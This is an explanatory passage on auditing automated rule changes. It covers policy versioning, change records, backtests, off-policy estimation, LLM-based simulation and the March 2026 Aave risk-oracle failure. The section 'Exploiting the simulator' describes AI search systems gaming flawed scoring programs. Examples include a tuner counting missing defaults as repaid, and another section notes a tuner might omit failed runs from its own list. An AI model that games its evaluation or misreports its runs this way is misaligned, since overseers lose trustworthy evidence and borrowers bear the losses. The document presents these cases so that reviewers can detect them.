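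According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, the revision is a string that the service supplying the bundle writes into the bundle's manifest. It may not be derived from the bundle's contents. One example uses a commit hash from Git, a system that tracks changes to files, but "version 14" would work equally well. Open Policy Agent can separately check a signed list of file hashes before it activates a bundle, but the decision log includes only the revision string, not those hashes.

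The lender could set the revision to a canonical hash of its rules and data. It would have to exclude the manifest from the hash, since the manifest contains the revision and a file can't practically include its own hash. The lender should also watch for missing log entries, because Open Policy Agent can be configured to drop them by rule or when they exceed a set rate. Even if the log showed no entries for version 14 after a certain hour, some servers could still be using it.

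### An application submitted twice

Suppose the lender approves version 15 and introduces it on 3 June 2026. It switches servers 1 to 4 at 09:00 and watches them for errors before switching servers 5 to 8 at 14:00. At 11:30 a man applies for a loan. The page freezes, so he submits the same form again four minutes later and reaches a different server.

| Field | First submission | Second submission |
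|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 11:30 | 11:34 |
| Server | 6 | 2 |
| Input hash | 51d8… | 51d8… |
| Score | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Policy version | 14 | 15 |
| Policy hash | 9c41… | e07b… |
| Action | Refer to a person | Approve |

The matching input hashes and scores show that neither his details nor the model's output changed. The policy hashes differ, and the limits in the two archived versions explain the different outcomes. Each server correctly applied the version it had. The lender still has to decide which outcome to honour. Ideally, its rollout plan would have settled that beforehand, for example by keeping each applicant on one version throughout.

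To find out which rule applied at 11:30 on 3 June, an investigator also has to know which server made the decision. Servers that fetch updates on their own schedules will run different versions for a short while, even when the lender intends to switch them all at once. Open Policy Agent's status reports list the revision active on each server and the times of its last successful download and activation. The investigator needs the activation time, which was about two seconds after the download in an older sample report.

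### When a rule took effect and when the lender recorded it

The lender also keeps a register of when each version was in force. At 08:45 on 3 June, an employee records that version 15 starts at 09:00 but forgets to mention the two stages. Someone notices the omission on 5 June and adds a correction.

| Recorded | Servers | What the entry states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June, 08:45 | All | Version 15 in force from 3 June, 09:00 |
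| 5 June, 16:20 | 5 to 8 | Version 14 in force until 3 June, 14:00; version 15 after that |

Each entry records both when the rule took effect and when the lender recorded that fact. Databases designed to keep both times are called bitemporal. To find out which rule the lender believed, as of a given date, to be in force at a particular moment, an investigator ignores every entry recorded after that date and takes the latest remaining entry that covers the moment and the server.

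On 4 June, the lender's register listed server 6 as running version 15 at 11:30 on 3 June. On 6 June, it listed version 14 for that same time. Suppose a complaints handler wrote to the man on 4 June that version 15 had applied to his first submission and that the referral was therefore a mistake. Her letter was wrong, but it agreed with the register when she wrote it. If the lender had overwritten the first entry, she would appear to have misread a correct register. If it had kept only the recording times, nobody could tell from the register when server 6 actually switched versions.

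She could have avoided the error by checking the decision record, which contained the hash of version 14. The register is evidence of which version the lender meant to apply, but the decision record is better evidence of which one a server actually used. An auditor needs both records to detect discrepancies between them.

The two times also differ when a rule applies retroactively. If the lender's board decides on 10 June that a new rule covers all applications since 1 June, a decision made on 3 June may need correcting, but the officer who made it broke no rule that existed then. Such arguments depend on a trustworthy recording time. An employee could backdate one, so Brömme's outside evidence that a record existed by a certain date is useful here.

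Facts that arrive after a decision belong in separate linked records, as corrections do. If the lender wrote a later default into the original decision record, a reader might assume the officer had known about it. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* requires this separation.

### How failures appear in the log

During an orderly staged rollout, updated servers log the new policy hash and the rest log the old one until the last server switches. In a disorderly rollout, the versions can alternate. During the outage at the network company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025, a database query generated a configuration file every five minutes. Cloudflare reported that the query produced bad data only when it ran on an updated part of the database cluster, so good and bad files went out in turn. The monitoring firm ThousandEyes found that the same test might succeed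 at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. A hash in every decision record could capture this alternation, which a register with one starting time per version could not.

A server using cached rules can still have an old policy hash after the other servers have updated. Open Policy Agent can start from a bundle saved on disk when it can't reach the bundle service, and it keeps its existing bundle if a new one fails the signature check. Both are reasonable ways to keep a service running, but the log won't show that a server used old rules if the logging program copies the version number from a central register instead of from the rules the server has loaded.

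An emergency edit shows up as a hash with no matching change record, and that record is where the reason for the change should be. This works only if the hash covers the edited setting. By default, Open Policy Agent blocks direct edits to anything loaded from a bundle, but an operator can limit the bundle to certain parts of the data and load the rest separately. If the lender loaded its thresholds separately, someone could raise the limit to 0.24 without changing the revision. The only trace would be a contradiction in the decision records, such as an approval at 0.22 under version 14.

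If a lender keeps its policies in Git, someone with enough access can point a tag such as "v14" at a different commit or replace a whole series of commits. Decision records that contain only the tag will then lead an auditor to the wrong rules without any warning. If the records contain the commit hash, the auditor will find that the tag no longer matches it or that the commit is gone. A hash of the policy itself is more useful still, because a commit hash also depends on earlier commits and details such as the author and date, so it can change when the rules have not. The archive of past versions should be stored where people who can rewrite the repository cannot alter it.

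A change to a hosted model that keeps its name is the hardest failure to detect. The lender's manifest contains the words "release 6.3", and its hash covers those words but not the model's weights, which stay with the supplier. If the supplier changes the model without renaming it, the scores change but every hash in the log stays the same. Beshane's prototype has the same limit because it records the model identity that the calling program gives it without authenticating it.

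The lender can look for such changes by sending the supplier the same few hundred test applications every morning and logging the scores. If the model normally returns identical scores for identical inputs, even one different score shows that something on the supplier's side has changed since the previous morning. Language models often vary their answers, so the lender would have to repeat each test and compare the spread of results. Even a good test set can miss a change that affects only applicants unlike those in it. When the tests detect a change, the lender learns only that it happened between two runs, and must treat the model version behind every score from that interval as uncertain.

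## Logging the reason for an AI-proposed change and the simulation behind it

The decision records from 3 June show servers switching from version 14 of LEND-7 to version 15, but not why the lender raised its approval limit. The reason belongs in the change record, along with the evidence that led someone to approve the change.

RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) outlines a government in which AI recommends policy changes and uses forecasts to rank the options, while officials make the final decision. The lender's credit manager is in a similar position. She relies on a forecast to approve a rule that software designed, and the same software may have selected that forecast.

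A change record should start with the hashes of the old and new versions and the exact difference between them, which a program can compute from the two archived files. It should then give the trigger, such as a scheduled search, a rise in defaults or a complaint, followed by the objective the tuner was optimising, its stated reason, the alternatives it rejected and the evidence for its choice. The alternatives are easy to leave out, but they help a reviewer judge the search. If the tuner tried only 0.24, for example, it had no other value to compare it with.

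The remaining fields, such as the approver's own reason and any conditions, concern the people who accepted the proposal. Ojewale and colleagues would link each approval to its supporting documents and have deployment records show who has the authority to reverse a change. The lender should also write down when that person must do so, because without an agreed rule they may be tempted to wait for more data while losses grow. Brömme would record the arguments, dissent and uncertainty in any structured discussion before a decision. The record should also include the lender's dated prediction, so that someone can compare it with what happened.

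### Objective, stated reason and approver's reason

The tuner is set to maximise automatic approvals while keeping their default rate at or below 2.75 per cent. According to its proposal, applicants who score from 0.20 to 0.24 "repay reliably and deserve a faster answer". The credit manager approves the proposal because her officers have a three-week backlog.

An auditor would check each of these facts differently. The objective is a setting that the auditor can read in the tuner's configuration. The stated reason is text that the tuner generated, and its faithfulness needs separate testing. The manager's reason matters because she had the authority to refuse, and the auditor can check it by asking her and looking up the backlog.

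They also require different corrections. If the objective rewards approvals without counting the cost of a default, the lender has to fix the tuner, or the next proposal will have the same fault. If the backlog clears in August, the manager's reason no longer applies, although the objective still favours version 15. If the log has only one "reason" field, someone will probably paste in the tuner's paragraph, since it is already written and reads well, and leave out both the objective and the backlog.

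### What each kind of evidence can show

A lender can estimate the effects of a rule in several ways before applying it to everyone.

| Method | What the lender does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Applies version 15 to past applications | Which decisions would change, and how the loans it made turned out | No outcomes for people it declined |
| Shadow running | Runs version 15 on live applications but acts on version 14 | Software faults, and how many current decisions would change | Only version 14's decisions produce outcomes |
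| Off-policy estimation | Reweights past outcomes by the probability of each past decision | The likely results of version 15, if chance played a part in past decisions | Fails for actions the old rule never took |
| Agent-based simulation | Has artificial applicants and brokers respond to version 15 | Possible reactions that past data don't contain | Real people may react differently |
| Limited rollout | Applies version 15 to some applicants | Real outcomes under the new rule | Slow, and its mistakes affect real people |

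Shadow running takes little effort and helps check whether old data still apply. If 6.5 per cent of past applications scored from 0.20 to just under 0.24, but 12 per cent of this month's do, the lender's applicants have changed since the backtest data were collected. A limited rollout gives the best evidence about defaults, but a borrower may take a year to default, so a trial that starts in June can't provide much of that evidence before the following summer.

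### The backtest for version 15

The tuner's backtest uses 40,000 applications that the lender decided under version 14 in 2024, and follows each loan for 12 months. Version 14 approved 22,000 of them automatically, and 440 of those borrowers (2 per cent) defaulted.

Version 15 would have approved another 2,600 applicants automatically. Under version 14, these applicants went to loan officers, who approved 1,000 and declined 1,600. Of the 1,000 who got loans, 70 (7 per cent) defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 1,600 would have repaid, because the lender never lent to them.

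If d is the default rate that those 1,600 would have had, the default rate on automatic approvals under version 15 is:

(440 + 70 + 1,600 × d) / 24,600

| Assumed value of d | Defaults | Overall rate | Against the 2.75% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 622 | 2.53% | Passes |
| 10.4% | About 676 | 2.75% | At the limit |
| 14% | 734 | 2.98% | Fails |

The change therefore passes only if the declined applicants would have defaulted at a rate below about 10.4 per cent. The only rate in the data for people with these scores is 7 per cent, and it comes from applicants the officers chose to approve. If the officers chose with any skill, the people they declined were riskier. Version 15 fails if the declined applicants were about one and a half times as risky as the approved ones, which seems plausible because the officers had read the payslips.

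The lender has the least evidence about the applicants whom the change affects most. The 1,000 people whom officers approved would get loans under either version, so version 15 only makes the process faster for them. All of the extra lending goes to the 1,600, who include applicants like the woman who scored 0.22 and was declined, and the backtest has no outcomes for any of them.

The limit is also rather lenient, because it applies to an average. Even at 7 per cent, the newly approved group would default three and a half times as often as the people version 14 approves automatically, but the 22,000 safer loans dilute the effect on the average. A tuner that maximises approvals under such a limit will tend to add riskier loans until the average reaches it. A separate limit for the new group would prevent this.

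The lender could narrow the range for d by buying credit-bureau data on how the declined applicants repaid loans from other lenders. However, those who found another lender may have been the better risks. A more direct approach is to lend to some declined applicants at random.

### Weighting past decisions by their probability

If chance played a part in past decisions, the lender can use off-policy estimation, which takes results obtained under one rule and estimates what another would have achieved. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the inverse-propensity estimator, on which most of the popular methods build:

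V = (1/n) × Σ [ p_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p_old(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] × rᵢ

V is the estimated average result of the new policy over n past cases. For case i, xᵢ is what the system knew, aᵢ is the action it took and rᵢ is the result. The fraction is the probability that the new policy would take that action divided by the probability that the old one would. An action therefore gets a large weight if the old policy rarely took it and the new one always would.

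If the lender had automatically approved a random tenth of the 2,600 applications in 2024, it would have made 260 loans, and perhaps 21 would have defaulted. Each of those defaults gets a weight of 10, so the estimate for the whole group is 210. Adding the 440 other defaults gives an overall rate of 2.64 per cent, which is within the limit. But 21 is a small number, and chance could easily have made it 12 or 30, so the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.3 to 3.0 per cent. The lender would need a larger trial to be confident.

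This calculation requires knowing that the probability was one in ten, so the lender must log the probability with each decision. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) includes it in every record, along with the context, the action and the result. The probability is hard to recover later because an entry reading "approved" is compatible with any probability above zero, and the lender may have approved one in ten in March and one in five in April.

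An analyst can try to estimate missing probabilities from the decisions themselves, but this works only if the log contains everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. The officers' decisions don't meet this condition because the log omits what they saw in the payslips. They approved 1,000 of the 2,600 applicants, or about 38 per cent, so each of the 70 defaults gets a weight of 2.6. The result is 182 defaults, or 7 per cent of 2,600, the same rate as among the approved applicants. Weighting this way amounts to assuming that the declined applicants were no riskier than the approved ones.

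The estimator fails when the old rule never took the new action. Version 14 never approved a score of 0.22 without an officer, so the probability of that action was zero and the log has no such cases to include in the sum. In effect, the estimator counts no defaults among the 2,600. It would put version 15's default rate at 440 out of 24,600, or 1.79 per cent, making the looser policy look safer than the one it replaces.

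More data would not correct the estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that it is wrong by exactly the expected result of the actions the old rule never took. In their example, results range from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. A search that relies on this estimator may select the bad policy even with unlimited data if that policy takes untried actions often enough.

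Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies: forbidding untried actions, estimating their results, and limiting how often a new policy may take them. They found the third particularly effective. Assuming a 7 per cent default rate for the 1,600 is a crude form of the second. Version 15 would take an untried action in 6.5 per cent of cases, so a tuner capped at 2 per cent could not have proposed it.

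Another option is to have the old rule try every action occasionally. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) notes that a minimum probability for every action would satisfy the estimator's requirement. For a lender, this would mean sometimes approving people with a score of 0.80, which would be expensive and bad for the borrowers. It makes more sense to concentrate the random approvals on scores where a change is under consideration. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, Douglas and colleagues got the same accuracy from 1,000 observations under a targeted rule as from 100,000 under one that chose uniformly at random.

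*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) offers a method for rules that involve no chance, using cases close to where the rule switches from one action to another. The lender could compare applicants just above and below 0.20, but would learn little about those who score 0.23.

### Applicants who respond to the new rule

Backtests and off-policy estimates assume that a new rule doesn't change who applies. Douglas and colleagues, for instance, assume that cases keep arriving from the same distribution and that one person's result doesn't depend on how the system treats others. A published or easily guessed approval limit can make the first assumption false. Once brokers notice that the lender approves more people instantly, they will send it more borderline clients and coach some of them to rearrange their debts before applying. A score of 0.22 may then represent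 a riskier person than it did in 2024.

A limited rollout could miss this, because brokers have little reason to adapt to a rule that covers one applicant in twenty. Agent-based simulation is meant for such cases. A researcher creates artificial people, gives them rules of behaviour and observes what happens as they interact. Many researchers now let a language model decide what each artificial person does, so they don't have to write the rules by hand. The lender could use a model to play thousands of borrowers and brokers who have just heard about version 15.

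Work from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to trust the numbers from such a simulation. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict how that person would respond in 19 new studies. The correlation between the predictions and people's real answers averaged about 0.20. On a separate accuracy measure, the model scored 0.748 with the detailed profiles and 0.746 with basic demographic facts, while random answers scored 0.629. The simulated people were also more rational than the real ones, which is a problem when simulating borrowers.

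Small choices in setting up a simulation can affect the result more than the policy being tested. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or betray the other. When they changed a character description from a paragraph to a bullet list with the same content, the cooperation rate in one model fell by 76 percentage points. The gap was about as large in a second model, 36 points in a third and only 1 point in a fourth. A lender that tested only the fourth model would have concluded that formatting doesn't matter. Ye and colleagues argue that claims about policy need the strictest checks of this kind, because readers may treat a simulated effect as a prediction.

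Simulations can also find effects that don't exist. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also gave statistically significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people. Another common problem is a lack of variety, which *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls the "average persona". *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review by Wu and colleagues in which most of the studies that measured variance found less of it than in human populations. Loan losses come from an unlucky or reckless minority, so a simulated population of average borrowers would probably understate them.

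Defenders of these simulations can point to uses where precise numbers matter less. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study in emergency preparedness, presents them as a complement to existing policy tools. Hullman and colleagues accept them for exploratory work, such as deciding which designs to test on people. To confirm an effect, they favour combining simulated responses with a sample of real ones and correcting statistically for the differences. For the lender, a simulation suggesting that brokers will exploit the new limit would be a good reason to monitor applications from brokers, but it shouldn't count towards the 2.75 per cent test.

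### Logging every run

A successful backtest means little to a reviewer who doesn't know how many others the tuner tried. Suppose that the tuner tests 30 independent changes, all of them worthless, and that a worthless change has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

With 100 candidates, the chance of a lucky pass is over 99 per cent. Searches of that size are now cheap. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used AI to search for better computer-system algorithms, scoring most candidates in simulators. They allowed up to 100 rounds per search, and most of their case studies took a few hours and cost no more than a few tens of dollars. The formula overstates the risk of a lucky pass when candidates' results aren't independent. For example, limits of 0.23 and 0.24 would approve many of the same people. A reviewer needs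 a list of the runs to estimate the actual risk.

Someone can also select a result by choosing how to design the simulation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) used 66 alternative configurations to redo part of a published study that relied on simulated survey respondents. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, depending on the configuration. Someone who ran all 66 could make the method look good or bad by choosing which one to report.

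Another team can check a simulation if the change record links to:

- the exact code, identified by its hash
- a stored snapshot of the data, with the rules for excluding cases
- the random seed, which lets someone else reproduce any step that involves chance
- the assumptions, including the values used for missing outcomes
- every run tried, including those that failed or that someone abandoned
- the acceptance limit, with proof that the lender set it before the first run

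If the lender chose the limit of 2.75 per cent after seeing a result of 2.53, the limit was not a real test. Ye and colleagues guard against the same problem with an audit card. This is a form on which researchers register the variations they will try, and what would count as preserving the claim, before they report results. The simulation service should record the list of runs itself, because a tuner that keeps its own list could omit the failures.

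Once the number of runs is known, the reviewer can demand stronger evidence. One method is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of candidates, so that each of 30 candidates must pass at about 0.17 per cent. A simpler check is to test the winning candidate once on applications that the tuner never used, such as those from early 2025. This guards against a lucky pass, but it doesn't help with the 1,600 missing outcomes, because officers declined people in 2025 too, and those outcomes are also missing.

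### Exploiting the simulator

A complete list of runs doesn't protect against a flaw in the simulator. An automated search keeps whatever scores well, including anything that does so only because of a mistake in the scoring program. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions their developers hadn't expected. Some were real discoveries, but others exploited flaws. One system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game because they made it appear to be succeeding.

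Searches that write their own code can find more inventive exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that a user of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, said it had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant. An AI critic that reviewed each experiment's set-up caught many common exploits in advance, but others still emerged during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can take over a search, because new candidates are derived from the highest scorers. The paper's system, Vesper, has a separate agent inspect each candidate and prevents suspected exploits from being used to generate new ones.

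The lender's tuner only adjusts numbers, but it could still exploit a bad backtest. Declined applicants have no entry in the defaults column, and a badly written program might read the empty cell as zero. The backtest would then give version 15 a default rate of 2.07 per cent. Raising the limit further would look even better, because officers declined more people at higher scores and each of them would count as a repaid loan. The tuner would end up favouring the applicants the lender knows least about, without intending to deceive or breaking a rule.

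The 12-month window is another weakness. If the tuner could also set repayment terms, it could give every borrower a one-year payment holiday and report no defaults.

Reviewers can look for such exploits by checking where the improvement comes from. The change record should state how much of a proposal's benefit depends on filled-in outcomes. For version 15, all of the benefit from extra lending depends on them. A second backtest, written by a different team and never used by the tuner, also helps. If the two backtests give very different results for the winning proposal, the tuner may have exploited a flaw in the first.

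### The change record for version 15

The lender's completed record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | LEND-7 version 14 (9c41…) to version 15 (e07b…) |
| Difference | Approval limit raised from 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Trigger | Scheduled monthly search, 20 May 2026 |
| Tuner's objective | Maximise automatic approvals with a 12-month default rate of at most 2.75% |
| Tuner's stated reason | "Applicants from 0.20 to 0.24 repay reliably and deserve a faster answer" |
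| Alternatives rejected | 0.22, because it adds fewer approvals; 0.26, because its estimated default rate exceeds the limit |
| Evidence | Backtest on 40,000 applications from 2024; links to code, data, seed and all 30 runs; limit set on 4 May 2026 |
| Result | 2.53% if the 1,600 declined applicants would have defaulted at 7%; 2.98% at 14% |
| Assumption on which approval depends | The 1,600 would have defaulted at a rate below 10.4%; the lender has no outcomes for them |
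| Dissent | Officer L-031: many of these applicants have seasonal incomes and may miss payments in winter |
| Approver and reason | Credit manager M-009: "Three-week backlog. I accept the assumption for six months because the rollback rule limits our losses" |
| Conditions | Review after 300 loans in the new group; approval expires on 3 December 2026 unless renewed |
| Rollback rule | Return to version 14 if more than 5% of borrowers in the new group miss two payments in a row; M-009 or the duty manager may order it |
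| Prediction | 7% of the new group's loans from June to August 2026 will default within 12 months; check on 1 September 2027 |

The assumption has its own row because a reader who saw only "2.53%, passes" would think the result had been measured. The manager may have been wrong to accept it, but the record shows that she knew it depended on an assumption.

The lender can't test the 10.4 per cent figure directly, because under version 15 no officer sorts these applicants and nobody can tell which of them would have been declined. But it can measure the default rate of the whole group. If the people whom officers would have approved default at 7 per cent and the rest at 10.4 per cent, the group's rate is about 9.1 per cent, provided the mix of applicants stays as it was in 2024. A rate clearly above 9.1 per cent would show that the assumption was wrong or that the applicants had changed.

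At the 2024 rate of applications, the lender would make about 650 such loans from June to August. The margin of error would be roughly two percentage points, so a result of 8 per cent would be inconclusive.

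## An automated change that went wrong: Aave, March 2026

Aave is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum and other public blockchains. Borrowers deposit one digital asset as collateral and borrow another, and holders of Aave's token vote on the rules. On 10 March 2026, an automated change to one setting cost 34 borrowers a total of about a million dollars. The change and its effects are on a public ledger, so anyone can check how much outsiders could recover of a full change record like the lender's record for version 15.

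### How a setting changes without a vote

Aave has thousands of settings, and a vote on every adjustment would be slow. Chaos Labs, the firm that managed Aave's risk from November 2022, therefore proposed "risk oracles", which adjust settings within limits that the token holders have approved. An update goes through four steps:

1. Chaos Labs' risk engine, which runs on the firm's own systems, calculates a new value.
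2. The engine publishes the value to a contract, meaning a program on the blockchain.
3. A contract called the Agent Hub checks that the update is still valid, that nobody has already applied it, and that enough time has passed since the last one.
4. A smaller contract, called an agent, checks the value against preset bounds and writes it into Aave.

The Agent Hub and its agents come from Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*, which token holders approved in November 2025. BGD Labs maintained much of Aave's code. For the first pilot of risk oracles, Chaos Labs had promised to confirm every recommendation by hand, but that step was gone by March 2026. According to Rekt's *Aave*, the Agent Hub applied the update without human review, one Ethereum block (about 12 seconds) after the engine submitted it.

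The engine appears to have been a conventional algorithm, not a learned model. Chaos Labs' July 2025 proposal, *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, describes formulas and statistics based on past yields, along with backtests. It calls the risk oracles "autonomous agents" but never AI. For the setting that caused the trouble, the engine only had to look up an exchange rate from some days earlier. Chaos Labs has mentioned building machine learning models during its years with Aave, but it hasn't linked them to this update. The engine's code is closed, so outsiders have to rely on Chaos Labs' description.

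### A ratio and a timestamp that did not match

The collateral in this case was wstETH, a token that represents ether on which the holder earns rewards. As the rewards accumulate, wstETH slowly gains value against a related token, stETH. Anyone who could fake a sudden jump in that exchange rate could borrow against value that didn't exist, so Aave limits the rate it will accept:

maximum rate = snapshot ratio + growth per second × seconds since the snapshot

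The snapshot ratio is a past exchange rate, and a separate setting, the snapshot timestamp, gives its date. If the market rate is above the maximum, Aave uses the maximum.

By March 2026, nobody had updated the wstETH snapshot for over a year. Its ratio was 1.1572, while the market rate was about 1.228. This did borrowers no harm, because a year or more of permitted growth had lifted the maximum above the market rate. According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, the engine set out to replace the old ratio with the rate from seven days earlier, 1.2282. But the contract allowed the ratio to rise by at most 3 per cent every three days:

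1.1572 × 1.03 ≈ 1.1919

EtherWorld's *Aave Oracle Misconfiguration Triggers 345 ETH Liquidations* reports that the engine then fell back, as programmed, on the highest ratio the contract would accept, which it retrieved from the contract and submitted. The timestamp had no such limit, so the engine set it to seven days earlier, as planned. The formula then added one week of growth to a ratio that was much too low, giving a maximum of 1.1939.

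The update therefore raised the ratio but lowered the maximum, because it discarded all the growth since the old snapshot. A week of growth added only about 0.002, so the timestamp would have had to be about four months old for a ratio of 1.1919 to produce a maximum at the market rate.

LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), a report by Aave's other risk firm, dates the update to about 11:46 UTC. It was the agent's first update, two hours after its final authorisation took effect. Within one block, Aave's price for wstETH fell from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77, while its price for ether stayed the same.

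Aave lets people borrow a larger share of their collateral's value when the collateral and the borrowed asset normally move together in price, as wstETH and ether do. A drop of about 2.85 per cent, which would not have mattered to a cautious borrower, therefore exposed some accounts to liquidation. In a liquidation, anyone can repay an overstretched borrower's debt and take collateral worth slightly more. Automated traders watch for these opportunities, and within two minutes they had carried out 47 liquidations on 34 accounts and taken about 10,938 wstETH. LlamaRisk found that all 34 accounts had been safe one block before the update.

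Chaos Labs had paused its updates by 13:13, and the price was correct again at 15:53, just over four hours after the error. A rollback rule like the one in the lender's change record would also have restored the price, but not returned anyone's collateral. When a change can do irreversible damage in two minutes, most of the protection has to come from checks made before it takes effect.

### What the published totals count

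News reports and post-mortems give several totals for the incident, partly because they count different things. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* took its figures from Chaos Labs' public dashboard, while LlamaRisk calculated its own. The error affected two Aave markets, Core and Prime.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $21.7 million | Collateral taken on Core alone (LlamaRisk) |
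| $26 million | "Liquidation volume" on both markets (Chaos Labs) |
| $26.6 million | Debt that liquidators repaid on both markets (LlamaRisk) |
| $26.9 million | Liquidations on both markets, from the dashboard (Protos) |
| $27.6 million | Collateral taken on both markets (LlamaRisk) |

None of these figures is the borrowers' loss, which LlamaRisk puts at about $1.03 million. About $761,000 of that came from liquidators taking collateral at too low a price, and the other $267,000 was the bonus that Aave gives liquidators. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reports that 34 accounts lost a combined $26 million, but that figure doesn't subtract the debts that the liquidators paid off for them.

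The next day, TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed refunding the borrowers about 512 ether from Aave's treasury. Recoveries, including 141.6 ether from a company that assembles Ethereum blocks, later reduced the expected net cost to about 317 ether. One participant supported the refund but wanted the firm responsible to repay the treasury, arguing that the firm would otherwise have little financial reason to test more carefully.

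### What the log held

The blockchain preserved the change well. According to Chaos Labs' integration guide, each risk oracle record contains the old value, the new value, the time, the type of update, an identifier, the market, a reference and optional additional data. The format has no required field for the reason, the simulation or the tests. An operator could still link a full change record, because the reference can point to outside documentation and the additional data can include a source, a confidence score or the strategy used. Neither Chaos Labs' post-mortem nor LlamaRisk's cites anything from those two fields.

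| Question | Where outsiders could find the answer |
|---|---|
| What changed, and when? | On the blockchain |
| What limit applied to the ratio? | On the blockchain, in the contract |
| What did the change do? | On the blockchain, in the prices and liquidations |
| What ratio was the engine aiming for? | In Chaos Labs' account |
| Why did it submit a reduced ratio with an unadjusted timestamp? | In Chaos Labs' account |
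| Which simulations and tests came before the update? | In Chaos Labs' account, in general terms |

By 19:45 UTC on the day of the incident, LlamaRisk had used the public record to identify the faulty update, work out that the ratio and the timestamp did not match, and calculate the loss. It could not determine why the engine had sent that combination. Chaos Labs had mentioned a "timestamp synchronization error", but LlamaRisk had no access to the software and could not confirm this.

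The target of 1.2282 is the most useful missing item. Because the engine submitted the reduced figure, a record of old and new values shows a rise from 1.1572 to 1.1919, which looks like an ordinary 3 per cent adjustment. If the record had also included the target, a simple program could have detected that the new value was well below it. The lender could have the same problem if its tuner backtests an approval limit of 0.24 but a safety rule allows a rise of only 0.02 at a time. It would then adopt 0.22 based on a backtest of 0.24. A change record should therefore include the software's target value, the value that took effect, and which of the two was tested.

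Automation had also removed the written rationale for at least one kind of change. Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Activation* describes how Chaos Labs used to change the limits on how much of an asset people could deposit or borrow. Staff ran a simulation, posted the rationale on Aave's forum, and needed a second signature from BGD Labs. The process was slow, and in about four months it involved 178 updates and 49 written analyses. The automated version offered a dashboard of changes and periodic performance reports instead. Chaos Labs' *Risk Oracles* says that each update's value, timestamp and other metadata ensure "transparency and auditability". An outsider can use these fields to audit what changed, but they don't include the reason for the change.

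Even so, a public list of changes can expose misbehaviour if the operator has also published what its software is supposed to do. LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) compared another Chaos Labs oracle's February updates with its specification. That oracle was meant to raise an interest-rate setting when an asset was running short. Instead, it first lowered the setting, which then fell below its published minimum.

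Someone also has to read the log. Rekt repeats a claim that the engine submitted a similar mismatch about a month before the incident, when the agent was not yet connected. If that is true, anyone could have found the warning on the blockchain.

### Chaos Labs' tests and LlamaRisk's criticism

Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update in replies to questions beneath its *Post-Mortem*. It said its simulation engine had supported Aave for over three years and through thousands of updates, and that every candidate value went through "extensive tests and rule-based validations". It called the failure a narrow edge case outside the scenarios it normally tested. The rate for wstETH moves by less than 0.1 per cent in a week, and the engine needed a rise of 6.1 per cent only because the snapshot was so old.

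That explains why routine tests missed the fault, but it is a weak excuse for missing it at launch. A large first correction was predictable, because the old snapshot was visible on the blockchain and Chaos Labs' proposal had cited the danger of old snapshots as a reason to automate the updates. The proposal had also limited increases in the ratio to 5 per cent every 14 days, and neither firm's post-mortem explains the change to 3 per cent every three days. A 5 per cent rise would still have left the price nearly 1 per cent too low.

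LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) calls the failure "deterministic and reproducible". Chaos Labs could have applied the update to a copy of the blockchain and checked, with one comparison, whether the new maximum was below the market rate. The contract's checks could not catch the problem because they limited how far the ratio could move but did not test the combined effect of the ratio and timestamp.

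LlamaRisk made four proposals:

- It should co-sign changes that the risk firms make by hand.
- Before token holders approve a new agent, an independent analyst should publish what would happen if it made the most extreme update its limits allow.
- Someone should review the agents already in use in the same way.
- LlamaRisk should be able to inspect the operator's tests in private, so that the operator need not publish its code.

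LlamaRisk was a competitor asking for more authority, and it had supported both the July proposal and the Agent Hub. But its argument about the missing test doesn't depend on its motives, and Chaos Labs promised much the same check. Chaos Labs said it would reject any update whose maximum fell below the current rate plus a margin for growth, and would choose a timestamp to suit whatever ratio the contract allowed. It was more cautious about automatically pausing liquidations after a sudden price drop. The maximum sometimes has to be below the reported rate to block a manipulated price.

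### After Chaos Labs left

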